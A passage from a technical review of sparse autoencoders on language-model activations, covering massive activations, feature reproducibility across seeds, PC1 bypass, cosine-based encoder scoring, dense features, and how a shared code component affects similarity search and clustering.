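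An L1 penalty breaks the tie because it grows with the sum of the strengths. A feature of unit length contributes at most its own strength along PC1, so the strengths must add up to at least 100. Only features that point exactly along PC1 reach that minimum.

Tiling also distorts ablation, in which researchers set a feature to zero and measure how much worse the language model's predictions get. Removing one feature of the 60° pair leaves a reconstruction of (50, 87) or (50, −87). The error has a length of 100, as large as if both features were removed, and most of it lies along the second axis, where there was nothing to reconstruct. A tile can therefore look important because it was cancelling part of another tile.

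Trained SAEs use far more than two tiles, probably because a massive activation gives each feature a raw score of roughly 100 times the alignment between its encoder direction and PC1. TopK then keeps the best-aligned features, whatever else they represent. In GPT-2, SAEs that allowed 32, 64 and 128 active features had medians of 35, 65 and 70 tiles, respectively. Doubling the dictionary size left the median at 64.

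### The most important features often fail to recur

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama-3.1 models and two Gemma-2 models. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation had dimensions, with 64 active per token, and was trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. For most models, they trained five SAEs with different random seeds. They ranked features by how much damage ablating them caused, then checked whether each of the top 50 had a counterpart in another run, defined as a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

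In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, an average of 43.5–48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart, compared with an expected 19–27 for 50 features chosen at random. In the Gemma models, where PC1 is weakest, most of the top 50 had a counterpart (87% in Gemma-2-2B and 92% in Gemma-2-9B).

The features that failed to recur were mostly tiles. Each SAE had 38–106 tiles, about 1% of its live features, and at most 2.6% of them had a counterpart in another run. Features almost perpendicular to PC1 recurred at the normal rate. Five of the ten SAEs had no feature closely aligned with PC1, but in the models that had one, it appeared in every run.

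Experiments on four models give direct evidence that the features cancel one another. Removing only the part of each top-50 feature perpendicular to PC1 did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact, so most of the damage came from parts that other features had been cancelling.

The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure a feature's importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's nonzero values in GPT-2 with other nonzero values of the same feature, 83% of the top 50 features recurred, compared with 5.5% when they replaced them with zeros. In Pythia-1.4B, switching from zeros to nonzero values raised the figure only to 27.5%. Leaving the first position out of the ranking raised the GPT-2 figure to 70% without retraining.

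### How PC1 inflates reconstruction scores

The usual reconstruction score weights each direction by its variance. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{total fraction unexplained} \approx (1 - w_1) \times \text{fraction unexplained outside PC1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.89% of the variance ($w_1$). The SAE missed 33% of the variance outside PC1, but that variance is only 0.11% of the total, so the SAE still explained 99.96% of the variance overall. This overall score understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890.

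This affects some public SAEs more than others. The median factor was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02–1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. OpenAI's SAEs first rescale each activation to a standard length, which largely removes the problem.

For Qwen Scope, the median factor was 98.8 on ordinary text. Its developers had excluded extremely long activations from training. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, excluding the longest 0.82% of activations reduced PC1's share from 99.1% to 2.5% and the factor to about 1.03. But an SAE trained without massive activations reconstructs them badly. With those tokens included, its squared error outside PC1 was 16–21 times the variance there.

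### What changes when PC1 no longer competes for features

Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. At the strongest setting, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the error outside PC1 hardly changed. In SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty, 95–100% of the top features recurred in all eight models tested.

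However, the penalty did not produce the single aligned feature of the two-dimensional example. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, and 72% of them now recurred. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the penalty makes the choice of features reproducible, but not that it concentrates PC1 in one feature. The penalty's strength must also be chosen carefully, since the same nominal strength left almost no features active in a separate GPT-2 experiment with a different training setup.

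Starting one feature along PC1 was less successful. It reduced the median number of tiles from 65 to 1 and raised the share that recurred from 5.5% to 68%, but the unexplained variance outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

The main remedy in the paper is PC1 bypass. For each centred activation $x$ and the unit vector $v_1$ along PC1, the SAE receives only

$$x - (v_1 \cdot x)\,v_1$$

After decoding, the removed part goes back into the reconstruction, so the language model still gets the signal it needs. In the models where important features had recurred less often than others, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in every other model. Inserting the reconstructions into Qwen-2.5-7B also damaged its predictions 44% less.

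The bypass adds one number per token to the 64 active features. When Delisle and Tan cut the active features to 63 to compensate, the SAEs kept 68–80% of the improvement in three models and 99.4% in Qwen.

If an SAE is already trained, researchers can instead leave PC1-aligned features out of the importance ranking. Doing so excluded 0.7–3.9% of live features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. The exclusion doesn't change the SAE's codes or reconstructions.

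### Mixed results on usefulness

Reproducible features are not necessarily more useful. Delisle and Tan tested how interpretable the 100 most important features were by having one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which texts activate it. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a text where the feature is active ranks above one where it is not (0.5 is guessing). In Pythia-1.4B, bypass raised the score from 0.55 to 0.73, or from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two language models swapped roles. Scores also rose in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two other Pythia models, but fell in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.84 to 0.74, and slightly in Gemma-2-2B. Randomly chosen features scored about the same with and without bypass, so the gains came mainly from a change in which features ranked as important.

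In sparse probing with 20 features on four classification tasks, the average accuracy of bypass and standard SAEs differed by less than one percentage point in every model. The probes averaged each feature over up to 64 tokens and selected the features most informative about the label, so they were unlikely to use tiles.

To test steering, Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. An edit counted as a success only if changing the subject switched the verb and changing another noun did not.

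| Model | Standard ranking | PC1-aligned features excluded | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Excluding the aligned features worked about as well as retraining, so in these models the standard SAE already contained usable features that the ranking had missed. Gemma gained nothing because its ranking had not favoured tiles.

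### Nearly identical codes for a small group of tokens

The feature counts in Delisle and Tan put a lower limit on how much the codes of massive activations overlap, although the paper does not report the mean code cosine. If tokens activate an average of $a$ features from a group of $n$, two random tokens share at least $a^2/n$ of them on average. The minimum occurs when all $n$ features fire equally often. The table applies this bound to features whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01, leaving out features that almost never fire.

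| | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with massive activations | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| PC1-aligned features in the SAE | 67 | 68 | 106 |
| Of these, active on a massive-activation token | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Shared by two such tokens, at least | 59 | 58 | 38 |
| PC1-aligned features active on an ordinary token | 2.9 | 1.3 | 27 |

In GPT-2, two tokens with massive activations share at least 59 of their 64 active features, compared with 1.3 for two random codes. The relative strengths of these features should also match, because the two activations point in nearly the same direction and every feature's raw score changes by about the same factor between them. The cosine between their codes is therefore probably close to 1, even if the tokens and their contexts are unrelated.

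This would barely change the overall mean code cosine, because few pairs fall within so small a group. The group is 0.8% of tokens in Qwen3-8B, so pairs within it make up 0.0064% of all pairs, and even identical codes could raise the mean by no more than 0.00006.

Measures that give longer codes more weight would show the problem clearly. Suppose the codes in this group are identical and 50 times as long as the others, which are unrelated to them and to one another. The group then accounts for 95% of the total squared length, so the top singular value's share is at least 0.95. The mean-norm ratio is about 0.29, while the mean code cosine stays near zero. Computing the mean code cosine separately for the longest activations would show that the crowding is confined to them.

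An L1 penalty would not make these codes more distinct. If a single aligned feature replaced the tiles, it would dominate the code of every massive activation, and the cosine similarity between these codes would still be close to 1. Bypass could help more, because the codes would then depend only on what remains after PC1 is removed.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a few extreme tokens may also affect the ordinary ones. As in ModernBERT, they pull the mean away from the other tokens, so centring gives the ordinary tokens a new offset. Estimated from reconstruction errors on ordinary tokens, $\gamma$ is about 0.7 in GPT-2, 0.9 in Pythia-1.4B and 4.4 in Qwen, where the offset affects 98% of the tokens.

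The bias could absorb this offset during training, but the 27 PC1-aligned features on a typical ordinary token suggest that it does not absorb all of it. By the same calculation as before, two ordinary Qwen tokens share at least 7 of these features on average, against 0.3 expected by chance. If the shared features are also strong, this SAE's mean code cosine could be high after all. Among the models in the table, measuring this cosine would be most informative for Qwen-2.5-7B.

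### Token length in the encoder's score

Length also matters for tokens whose activations are long but not massive. The encoder's dot product is

$$w_i \cdot x = \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert \cos(x, w_i)$$

so doubling the length of an activation doubles every feature's score before the bias. Most language models rescale activations to a standard length before each block reads them, and so largely ignore this difference. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the lengths of pairs of activations in Qwen3-8B. Swapping directions changed the model's output 87 to 2,560 times as much, depending on the layer.

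The effect on codes depends on the activation rule. Per-token TopK ranks features within one token, so a longer activation gives a longer code with the same direction if the biases are small. BatchTopK compares scores across tokens, so a longer activation can push more features over the threshold. With a threshold of 4, raw scores of (6, 3, 1) give the code (6, 0, 0). Doubling the activation gives the code (12, 6, 0). The two codes have a cosine similarity of 0.89, although the activations point the same way.

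Naihin and Stambler replaced the score with

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\, \lVert x \rVert^{a} \cos(x, w_i) + b_i$$

where $x$ is the activation after subtracting the decoder bias. The exponent $a$ sets how much length counts, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1, as in the ordinary dot product. The SAE learns $a$ and the scale $b$ during training. A pure cosine without either parameter failed, leaving 97% of features dead, because scores between −1 and 1 were too small to rebuild long activations.

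The main experiment used BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features, trained on 500 million tokens from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. One version learned a single exponent for all features, and another learned a separate one for each feature. Top-1 probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best feature, averaged over eight datasets.

| | Standard | One exponent | Exponent per feature |
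|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Top-1 probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Variance explained, longest quarter of activations | −184 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy on sentiment | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 |
| Learned exponent | none | 0.26 | 0.08 on average |

The exponents started at zero, and no feature's exponent rose above 0.5. The largest gains were in detecting languages and programming languages, but the per-feature version was still 9.1 points ahead without those two datasets. Individual features were no easier to interpret, with about 20% passing an automated test in each SAE.

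Negative variance explained means that the reconstruction is worse than guessing the average. On the longest quarter of activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. Naihin and Stambler explain that this hardly affected the overall score because the score for each quarter divides the error by the variance within that quarter. The longest quarter probably includes the massive activations that Delisle and Tan found at the same layer of Qwen3-8B. These massive activations would make up only about 3% of the quarter, so its average does not show whether the other long activations have the same problem.

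### Are the missing features absent or misread?

Naihin and Stambler attribute most of the probing gap to features that the standard SAE never learns. They matched 8,661 features between the two dictionaries by activation pattern and decoder direction. Among the standard SAE's other 55,789 live features, 86% of firings were on the longest quarter of activations, compared with 57% for the per-feature SAE's unmatched features. When the probes could use only matched features, the gap shrank from 14.9 to 2.0 points.

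Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They took a standard SAE trained on 50 million tokens and, without changing its weights, computed its scores with the cosine formula. Top-1 accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost matching the 0.766 of an SAE trained with that formula. Computing the cosine-trained SAE's scores with ordinary dot products lowered its accuracy to 0.698. So after this much training, the standard dictionary already contained directions that worked almost as well, but the lengths of the token vectors obscured them in the codes. The swap also reduced the variance explained by about 0.1 in both cases, so using the cosine formula on an existing SAE can improve accuracy but worsen reconstruction.

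At 50 million tokens, cosine scoring raised top-1 accuracy with per-token TopK (from 0.731 to 0.802) as well as with BatchTopK (from 0.530 to 0.648). Accuracy rose consistently, but the size of the gain at this budget is uncertain because standard BatchTopK SAEs with the same stated settings scored 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in different experiments.

Sentiment is the only dataset where the per-feature version did worse than the standard SAE, by 3.5 points. Naihin and Stambler suggest that length carries useful information about sentiment. The version with a single exponent scored slightly higher than the standard SAE there. The advantage was also smaller on Gemma-2-2B (3.4 points), and it disappeared in the deep layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B. Those models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average entry before rescaling, and Naihin and Stambler think it may preserve some information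 about length.

Naihin and Stambler do not report the mean code cosine either. Their score should shorten the codes of massive activations without making them more distinct, since activations that point the same way have the same cosine with any given encoder direction. With an exponent of 0.26, an activation 100 times as long as another gets scores only about 3.3 times as large, if the biases are small. If such activations made up 0.8% of tokens, their codes would account for about 8% of the total squared length of all codes, down from 99% with the ordinary dot product. The top singular value's share could fall sharply while the codes within this group remained almost identical.

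## Do trained autoencoders show this, and is a shared feature a fault?

No published study appears to report the mean cosine similarity between a trained SAE's codes for unrelated tokens, so it is unknown how common latent degeneration is. The closest measurements either subtract the average code first or compare groups of inputs without reporting an average. Dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, have been documented better. Many trained SAEs have them, and researchers disagree about whether they are a fault.

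### What researchers have measured on codes

*Priors in Time* comes nearest to a mean code cosine. The team trained SAEs on a billion activations from layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B and ran them on 50 stories that GPT-5 had written with clear boundaries between events. They subtracted the average code, then compared tokens from the same event and tokens from different events. Standard SAEs generally gave low similarity in both cases. Draft tables left in the text of the conference PDF suggest these approximate averages:

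| SAE | Same event | Different events |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| TopK | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| BatchTopK | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Centring removes the very component that latent degeneration would add, so these figures cannot show whether the raw codes were crowded.

The ReLU values are also higher than they should be. If centred codes are about equally long, their average cosine over all pairs must be close to zero. A few very long codes could explain this, because they pull the average code towards themselves, and subtracting it then leaves the same negative offset in every other code. Or the team may have averaged over all 50 stories but compared tokens within one story, which would leave the story's topic in the codes.

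Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, plotted the cosine between the codes of pairs of inputs, grouped by class. Their simplest dataset had clusters of points in two dimensions, some near the origin and some far from it. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on everything to one side of a straight line, and no line separates a cluster near the origin from all the others. Both kinds of SAE gave similar codes to three different clusters, while TopK did so only for pairs of clusters. Codes can therefore be similar because of how the classes are arranged, even without a constant offset.

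The problem was much milder on the activations of trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on a two-layer transformer that had learned an artificial grammar, and on DINOv2, an image model, with images from ten classes. Codes from different parts of speech, or from different image classes, were mostly dissimilar. A strong shared component would have made them similar, so this is direct evidence against severe crowding in those SAEs, though they were small, with only 200 features for the image model. In most designs, individual features still fired together across classes, so comparing features again gave a different result from comparing codes.

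Clustering provides weaker evidence. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, compared activations with their codes for three sets of words in three language models. (This is a different group from those that studied massive activations.) They compressed both sets of vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and then looked for clusters. The results for layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B were typical:

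| Words | Clusters, before and after encoding | Intrinsic dimension within clusters | Total distance linking cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 21 → 18 | 2.77 → 3.00 | 199 → 114 |
| Weekdays | 8 → 6 | 3.80 → 4.24 | 80 → 68 |
| Chemical elements | 23 → 22 | 2.89 → 3.13 | 173 → 102 |

Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways nearby points vary. It rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and word set, so encoding usually added variety within clusters. The cluster centres moved closer together in eight of the nine, but this is not reliable evidence of crowding because UMAP does not preserve distances well enough to compare the total distances between centres before and after encoding.

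None of these measures would reliably detect a shared component. Adding the same vector to every code doesn't change the differences between codes, so the clusters stay the same. Rescaling the codes afterwards shrinks those differences, but by a similar factor for every pair, so the clusters should change little.

A matching task offers indirect evidence that common features do dominate some comparisons. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used codes to find the same concept in two databases, such as "trainstation" in one and "RailwayStation" in the other. They used a public SAE with 131,072 features and an L0 of 114, trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Ranking candidates by the cosine between plain codes worked worse than using the original activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. Yang and colleagues then multiplied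 each feature by

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1 + n_j}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of concepts and $n_j$ is the number on which feature $j$ fires. A feature that fires on every concept gets a weight of zero. With this change, the codes beat the activations on every task. In matching Russian terms to English ones, the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank rose from 0.25 to 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the activations.

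Frequent features therefore contributed enough to the plain cosine to obscure the useful ones. But each code in this experiment was an average over a concept's tokens and contexts, which strengthens whatever the tokens share, so we can't infer the mean cosine between single-token codes from this result.

### What published firing rates imply

Researchers often publish how frequently each feature fires, and these rates limit how high the mean code cosine can be. Let $p_j$ be the share of tokens on which feature $j$ fires, and let $u_j$ be its entry in a code scaled to length one. In a large sample, the mean code cosine is the sum of the squared averages of these entries. Since $u_j$ is zero except on a fraction $p_j$ of tokens, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(\mathbb{E}[u_j])^2 \leq p_j\,\mathbb{E}[u_j^2]$. Adding over features,

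$$\bar{c} \;\leq\; \sum_j p_j\,\mathbb{E}[u_j^2] \;\leq\; \max_j p_j$$

The last step holds because the average squared entries add up to one. The mean code cosine therefore cannot exceed the firing rate of the most frequent feature, however strong that feature is. A mean of 0.9 requires a feature that fires on at least 90% of tokens. An SAE in which no feature fires on more than half of all tokens has a mean code cosine of at most 0.5.

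With this bound, we can rule out severe degeneration in some SAEs without computing any codes. The bound cannot confirm degeneration, since an always-on feature may be very weak. It also doesn't rule out severe degeneration in SAEs generally, since earlier studies cited in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found features active on more than 50% of tokens.

Firing rates also give a rough estimate of how many features two unrelated tokens share. The expected number is the sum of the squared firing rates, $\sum_j p_j^2$, whether or not the features tend to fire together. An example is the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. *Dense SAE Latents* reports that 21 features of one type make up 20% of the dense features there, which implies about 105 dense features in total. Seven of the 21 have published firing rates, which range from 11% to 16%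 and average 14%.

The table assumes that 100 features are active per token, that the dense features all fire at one rate, and that the other features all fire at another. Unequal rates within either group would raise the overlap, so the table's figures are low estimates.

| Average firing rate of the 105 dense features | Dense features active per token | Features shared by two tokens | Support overlap |
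|---|---|---|---|
| No dense features, all rates equal | 0 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.008 |
| 20% | 21 | 4.6 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 31.5 | 9.7 | 0.05 |

Even at the lowest rate that counts as dense, these 105 features more than double the overlap expected by chance. At a rate of 20%, two unrelated tokens share over seven times as many features as they would if all rates were equal, but still fewer than 5 of 100. An autoencoder can therefore have many moderately dense features without having nearly identical codes.

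Karne measured an overlap of 0.13 between unrelated sentences, which is higher than any value in the table, but used a different model and only the ends of sentences.

### Evidence that dense features reflect the activations

*Dense SAE Latents* tests whether dense features come from the SAE's training or from the activations. The team trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and found the subspace spanned by the decoder directions of its dense features. After they removed that subspace from the activations, a new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense features, dense features still appeared. The results were similar with 16,384 and 32,768 features. The number of dense features levelled off within about 100,000 training steps and did not fall with longer training.

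The experiment shows that something in the activations produces dense features, so they are not just an accident of optimisation, but it does not show that their source is useful. If the subspace contained a large constant offset, removing the subspace would also remove the offset, and the features that reconstructed the offset would no longer be needed.

The shape of the features provides better evidence against a constant offset. Dense features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Codes cannot contain negative entries, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, such as being early or late in a sentence. The team scored each feature by

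$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $w$ is an encoder direction and $d$ a decoder direction. If both cosines are close to −1, the score is close to 1. Two near-identical features would also score close to 1, but the team checked for such duplicates and found none. Most features that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

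A constant offset always points the same way, so reconstructing it takes only one feature of an opposing pair. Opposing pairs suggest a quantity that varies from token to token. They also limit crowding, because if the two features never fire together, their firing rates add up to at most 100%, and neither can fire on every token if the other ever fires. When one pair dominates the codes and each feature fires on half the tokens, the mean code cosine is about 0.5.

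### Six kinds of dense feature

The team then examined what the dense features in Gemma Scope respond to and proposed six classes, each with an automatic test.

| Class | What the features track | Main location | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph: before layer 10; text: all layers | Rank correlation with the distance stronger than 0.4 |
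| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Middle layers | Over 75% of changes caused by steering go in the expected direction |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token; some affect the model's confidence | Last layers | Over 20% of the encoder direction's length lies in these directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer | At least 90 of the 100 tokens a feature most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
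| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers | Word type predicts firing with an AUROC above 0.75 |
| PCA | The first principal component of the activations | Across layers | Cosine with PC1 above 0.75 |

It makes sense for some of these quantities to be present on every token. Predicting a full stop, for example, depends on how far into the sentence the token is. The paragraph features did not respond to line breaks that the team inserted, so they seem to track real changes of paragraph rather than formatting.

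Nullspace features are harder to interpret from the text that activates them. They lie along directions that have almost no effect on the unembedding matrix's output, and they make up 40% of the dense features at layer 25. The team removed some of these directions from the model's activations and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Removing one direction had a particularly large effect, which shrank when the team froze the rescaling step before the output. This suggests that the direction adjusts the model's confidence through that step. Other nullspace features had little effect on entropy, and their function remains unknown.

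The context-binding features are the most unusual. One opposing pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether such features influence the model, the team steered it towards each side of a pair while it continued a text. Another language model judged which side the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs reported in most detail, 2–5% of judgements were "unclear" when the judge saw examples of each feature from the same text, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. The features may act as temporary labels whose meaning depends on the context, but the team could not rule out that they have a fixed but very abstract meaning.

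More than half of the dense features remain unexplained, and those counted as explained include the PCA features, which pass a geometric test but have no clear meaning. The team suspects that some dense features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Others may be mixtures of real dense quantities. Because dense features fire together so often, an SAE can replace the true directions with combinations of them and reconstruct the activations equally well. The subspace would then carry real information even if no single feature in it had a clear meaning.

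A meaningful feature can still make unrelated codes more alike. Two tokens that each begin a sentence share a position feature, even if one sentence is about cooking and the other is about tax law. A context-binding feature could be even more misleading in comparisons across documents, because it might stand for a casino in one document and a hospital in another. It would still help to separate topics within each document. Whether a shared feature is a fault therefore depends partly on which tokens are being compared.

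### Codes that should be alike

Some similarity between codes is desirable, because tokens in the same passage share context. *Priors in Time* found that in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the previous 500 activations could explain up to 80% of the variance of the next one. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would explain only about 22%. A code that described each activation faithfully would probably carry much of this context from one token to the next.

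Standard SAEs have no term in their loss that rewards such continuity. The sparsity penalty applies to each token separately and is then added up, which is mathematically the same as assuming that

$$P\big(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_T)\big) \propto \prod_t e^{-\lambda S(f(x_t))}$$

Under this assumption, one token's code carries no information about the next token's code. Training can still give neighbouring tokens similar codes, since similar activations need similar reconstructions. But training doesn't reward the SAE for using the same features in those reconstructions.

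The codes of standard SAEs followed the current word more than the passage. When the team grouped a story's tokens by code, the groups reflected each token's word rather than the event it belonged to. The team also split the activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part of equal strength. On a scale from 0 to 1, the structure of standard SAE codes had a similarity of 0.35–0.37 to the slow part and 0.54 to the fast part.

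*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) offers a likely explanation. SAE features tend to form around the most common short sequences of tokens, and in one test 76% of the features could each be activated by a single token. Two occurrences of the same common word may therefore have similar codes even in unrelated documents. This is another reason to analyse pairs of identical words separately.

The team's alternative SAE uses attention over earlier tokens to predict part of each code, and applies the sparsity constraint only to the rest. The predicted part was much more similar within events than between them, and it matched the slow part of the activations with a score of 0.75. Its reconstruction error was about the same as that of standard SAEs. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* pursues the same goal by adding a term to the loss.

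These results point to the opposite fault from latent degeneration. The TopK and BatchTopK codes had little in common even when their tokens belonged to the same event, at least after centring. Comparing the codes of token pairs within and across documents can distinguish degeneration from context tracking and from this opposite fault. Degenerate codes would be similar in both cases, while codes that track context would be similar only within documents. If the codes are dissimilar in both cases, the SAE is probably splitting shared content across different features.

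### The case that dense features are artefacts

Some shared features could carry little information about the text. An offset that the bias has not absorbed can keep features permanently active, and features partly aligned with PC1 can fire together on massive activations. *Dense SAE Latents* gives possible evidence of the offset mechanism. Across layers, a group of features that fired very often had decoder directions closely aligned with the SAE's decoder bias, in the same or the opposite direction. Since the bias usually approximates the average activation, these features may be correcting a poorly fitted constant, or they may be tracking a real signal that happens to vary along the same line.

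Long activations can create shared features too. The features that Naihin and Stambler found only in their standard SAE fired mainly on the longest quarter of activations. On those tokens, the features were on average 48 times as strong as the average across all tokens, and they made up most of the active features BatchTopK allowed. Two long activations could therefore share strong features even if their content differs. These features may not fire often across the whole dataset, so a search based only on firing rates could miss them.

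Some researchers have added penalties to the training loss to remove dense features. *Dense SAE Latents* argues that this may discard real information, and the retraining experiment supports that concern where the dense subspace carries a varying signal. The experiment does not support keeping every dense feature as it is. An SAE could represent the same subspace separately from its sparse code.

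### Tests that distinguish content from artefact

Retraining is more informative when researchers remove only part of the dense subspace. Each change in the table removes one possible cause, so dense features that disappear after the change probably depended on that cause.

| Change before retraining | What it removes | What it means if a dense feature disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average activation | A constant, which carries no information about the token | The feature was reconstructing an offset |
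| Scale every activation to the same length | Differences in length | The feature depended on length |
| Remove PC1 | Often the direction of massive activations | The feature was reconstructing PC1 |
| Remove the dense subspace | Everything the dense features represent | The cause is in the activations, but may be content or artefact |

Subtracting the average is the clearest test, because it removes no information that distinguishes one token from another. The comparison needs several random seeds, because a feature might disappear by chance in a single run. It should also match features by direction and firing pattern, since a drop in the number of dense features would not show which ones had disappeared.

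Comparing tokens from different documents can identify what a surviving feature responds to. Karne's study provides a model by using pairs of texts that differ in one property at a time. For example, it measures the overlap between the Cyrillic and Latin versions of a Serbian sentence, then compares this with the overlap for a random partner that shares only surface properties. For dense features, the same approach would match tokens from unrelated documents by position, word or length, one property at a time. If two codes share a feature only when both tokens begin a sentence, the feature probably tracks position. If they share it whatever the researchers vary, it behaves like a constant.

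Ablation can then show whether the language model uses the feature's variation. Replacing the feature's value on every token with its average removes the variation but keeps the constant part. Setting the value to zero is a poor test because it removes both. If the model's predictions get worse when the average is used, the variation carries information that the model uses. If they stay the same, the variation has no measurable effect on those predictions, and a fixed bias could replace the feature.

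## Which uses of the codes does a shared component harm?

A component that is the same in every code affects methods that use the angle between codes, such as similarity search, and methods that use the size of single entries, such as listing the top features for researchers to read. It has no effect on methods that use only the differences between codes.

### What a constant leaves unchanged

Adding the same vector $s$ to every code does not change the distance between any two of them:

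$$\lVert (f(a)+s) - (f(b)+s) \rVert = \lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert$$

Adding the always-on feature raises the cosine between the codes of "river" and "seven" from 0 to 0.93 but leaves the distance between them at 3.7. Any method that relies only on distances therefore gives the same result with or without the feature. One example is k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.

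A linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, can also adapt. If the original probe computes $w \cdot f + c$, changing the intercept $c$ recovers exactly the same boundary:

$$w \cdot (f + s) + (c - w \cdot s) = w \cdot f + c$$

In practice the match may be imperfect. Some probes have no intercept or penalise a large one, training can converge slowly when one feature is much larger than the rest, and low-precision arithmetic can round away small differences next to a large constant. These are problems with fitting the probe, and a high mean code cosine does not prove that the codes have lost information.

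The codes can lose information when the part that varies between tokens changes. If the varying entries shrink tenfold, the two codes become (10, 0, 0.3, 0.1) and (10, 0.2, 0, 0), and the distance between them falls to 0.37. A probe can still separate them, but it needs weights ten times as large, which makes the usual penalty on squared weights 100 times as large.

The varying part can also lose rank, meaning it uses fewer independent directions. If feature 4 stopped firing, "river" and any token that had differed from it only in feature 4 would both have the code (10, 0, 3, 0), and no probe or later correction could separate them. The variance and effective rank of the centred codes can distinguish this loss from a harmless offset, which the mean code cosine cannot do.

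### Search, thresholds and clusters

In the always-on population, each code has 4 large features at 30 and 60 smaller ones at 1.5. Suppose a search starts from one token, and a related token shares 20 of its 60 smaller features while an unrelated token shares none of them.

| Measure | Related | Unrelated | Related, large features removed | Unrelated, large features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
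| Distance | 13.4 | 16.4 | 13.4 | 16.4 |
| Dot product | 3,645 | 3,600 | 45 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0.976 | 0.964 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Support overlap | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0 |

The related token still ranks first by every measure. If the shared component is perfectly constant, lies on features of its own and has a squared length $S$ much larger than that of the varying part, the cosine is approximately

$$1 - \frac{\lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert^2}{2S}$$

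Ranking by cosine then gives nearly the same order as ranking by distance.

The order becomes unreliable when the shared features vary in strength. If the related token has its shared features at 35, 25, 35 and 25 instead of 30, its cosine with the starting token falls to 0.963, just below the unrelated token's 0.964. The dot product is even more sensitive. If the unrelated token's shared features are at 30.5, less than 2% stronger than the related token's, its dot product rises to 3,660 and it ranks above the related token.

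A fixed cosine threshold can fail even when cosine ranks the pairs correctly. A rule that treats any pair with a cosine above 0.95 as near-duplicates would accept every pair in this population. Only a threshold between 0.964 and 0.976 separates related from unrelated tokens, and that range would be different for another SAE. Clustering methods that link all items above a chosen cosine have the same weakness and could put every token in one cluster.

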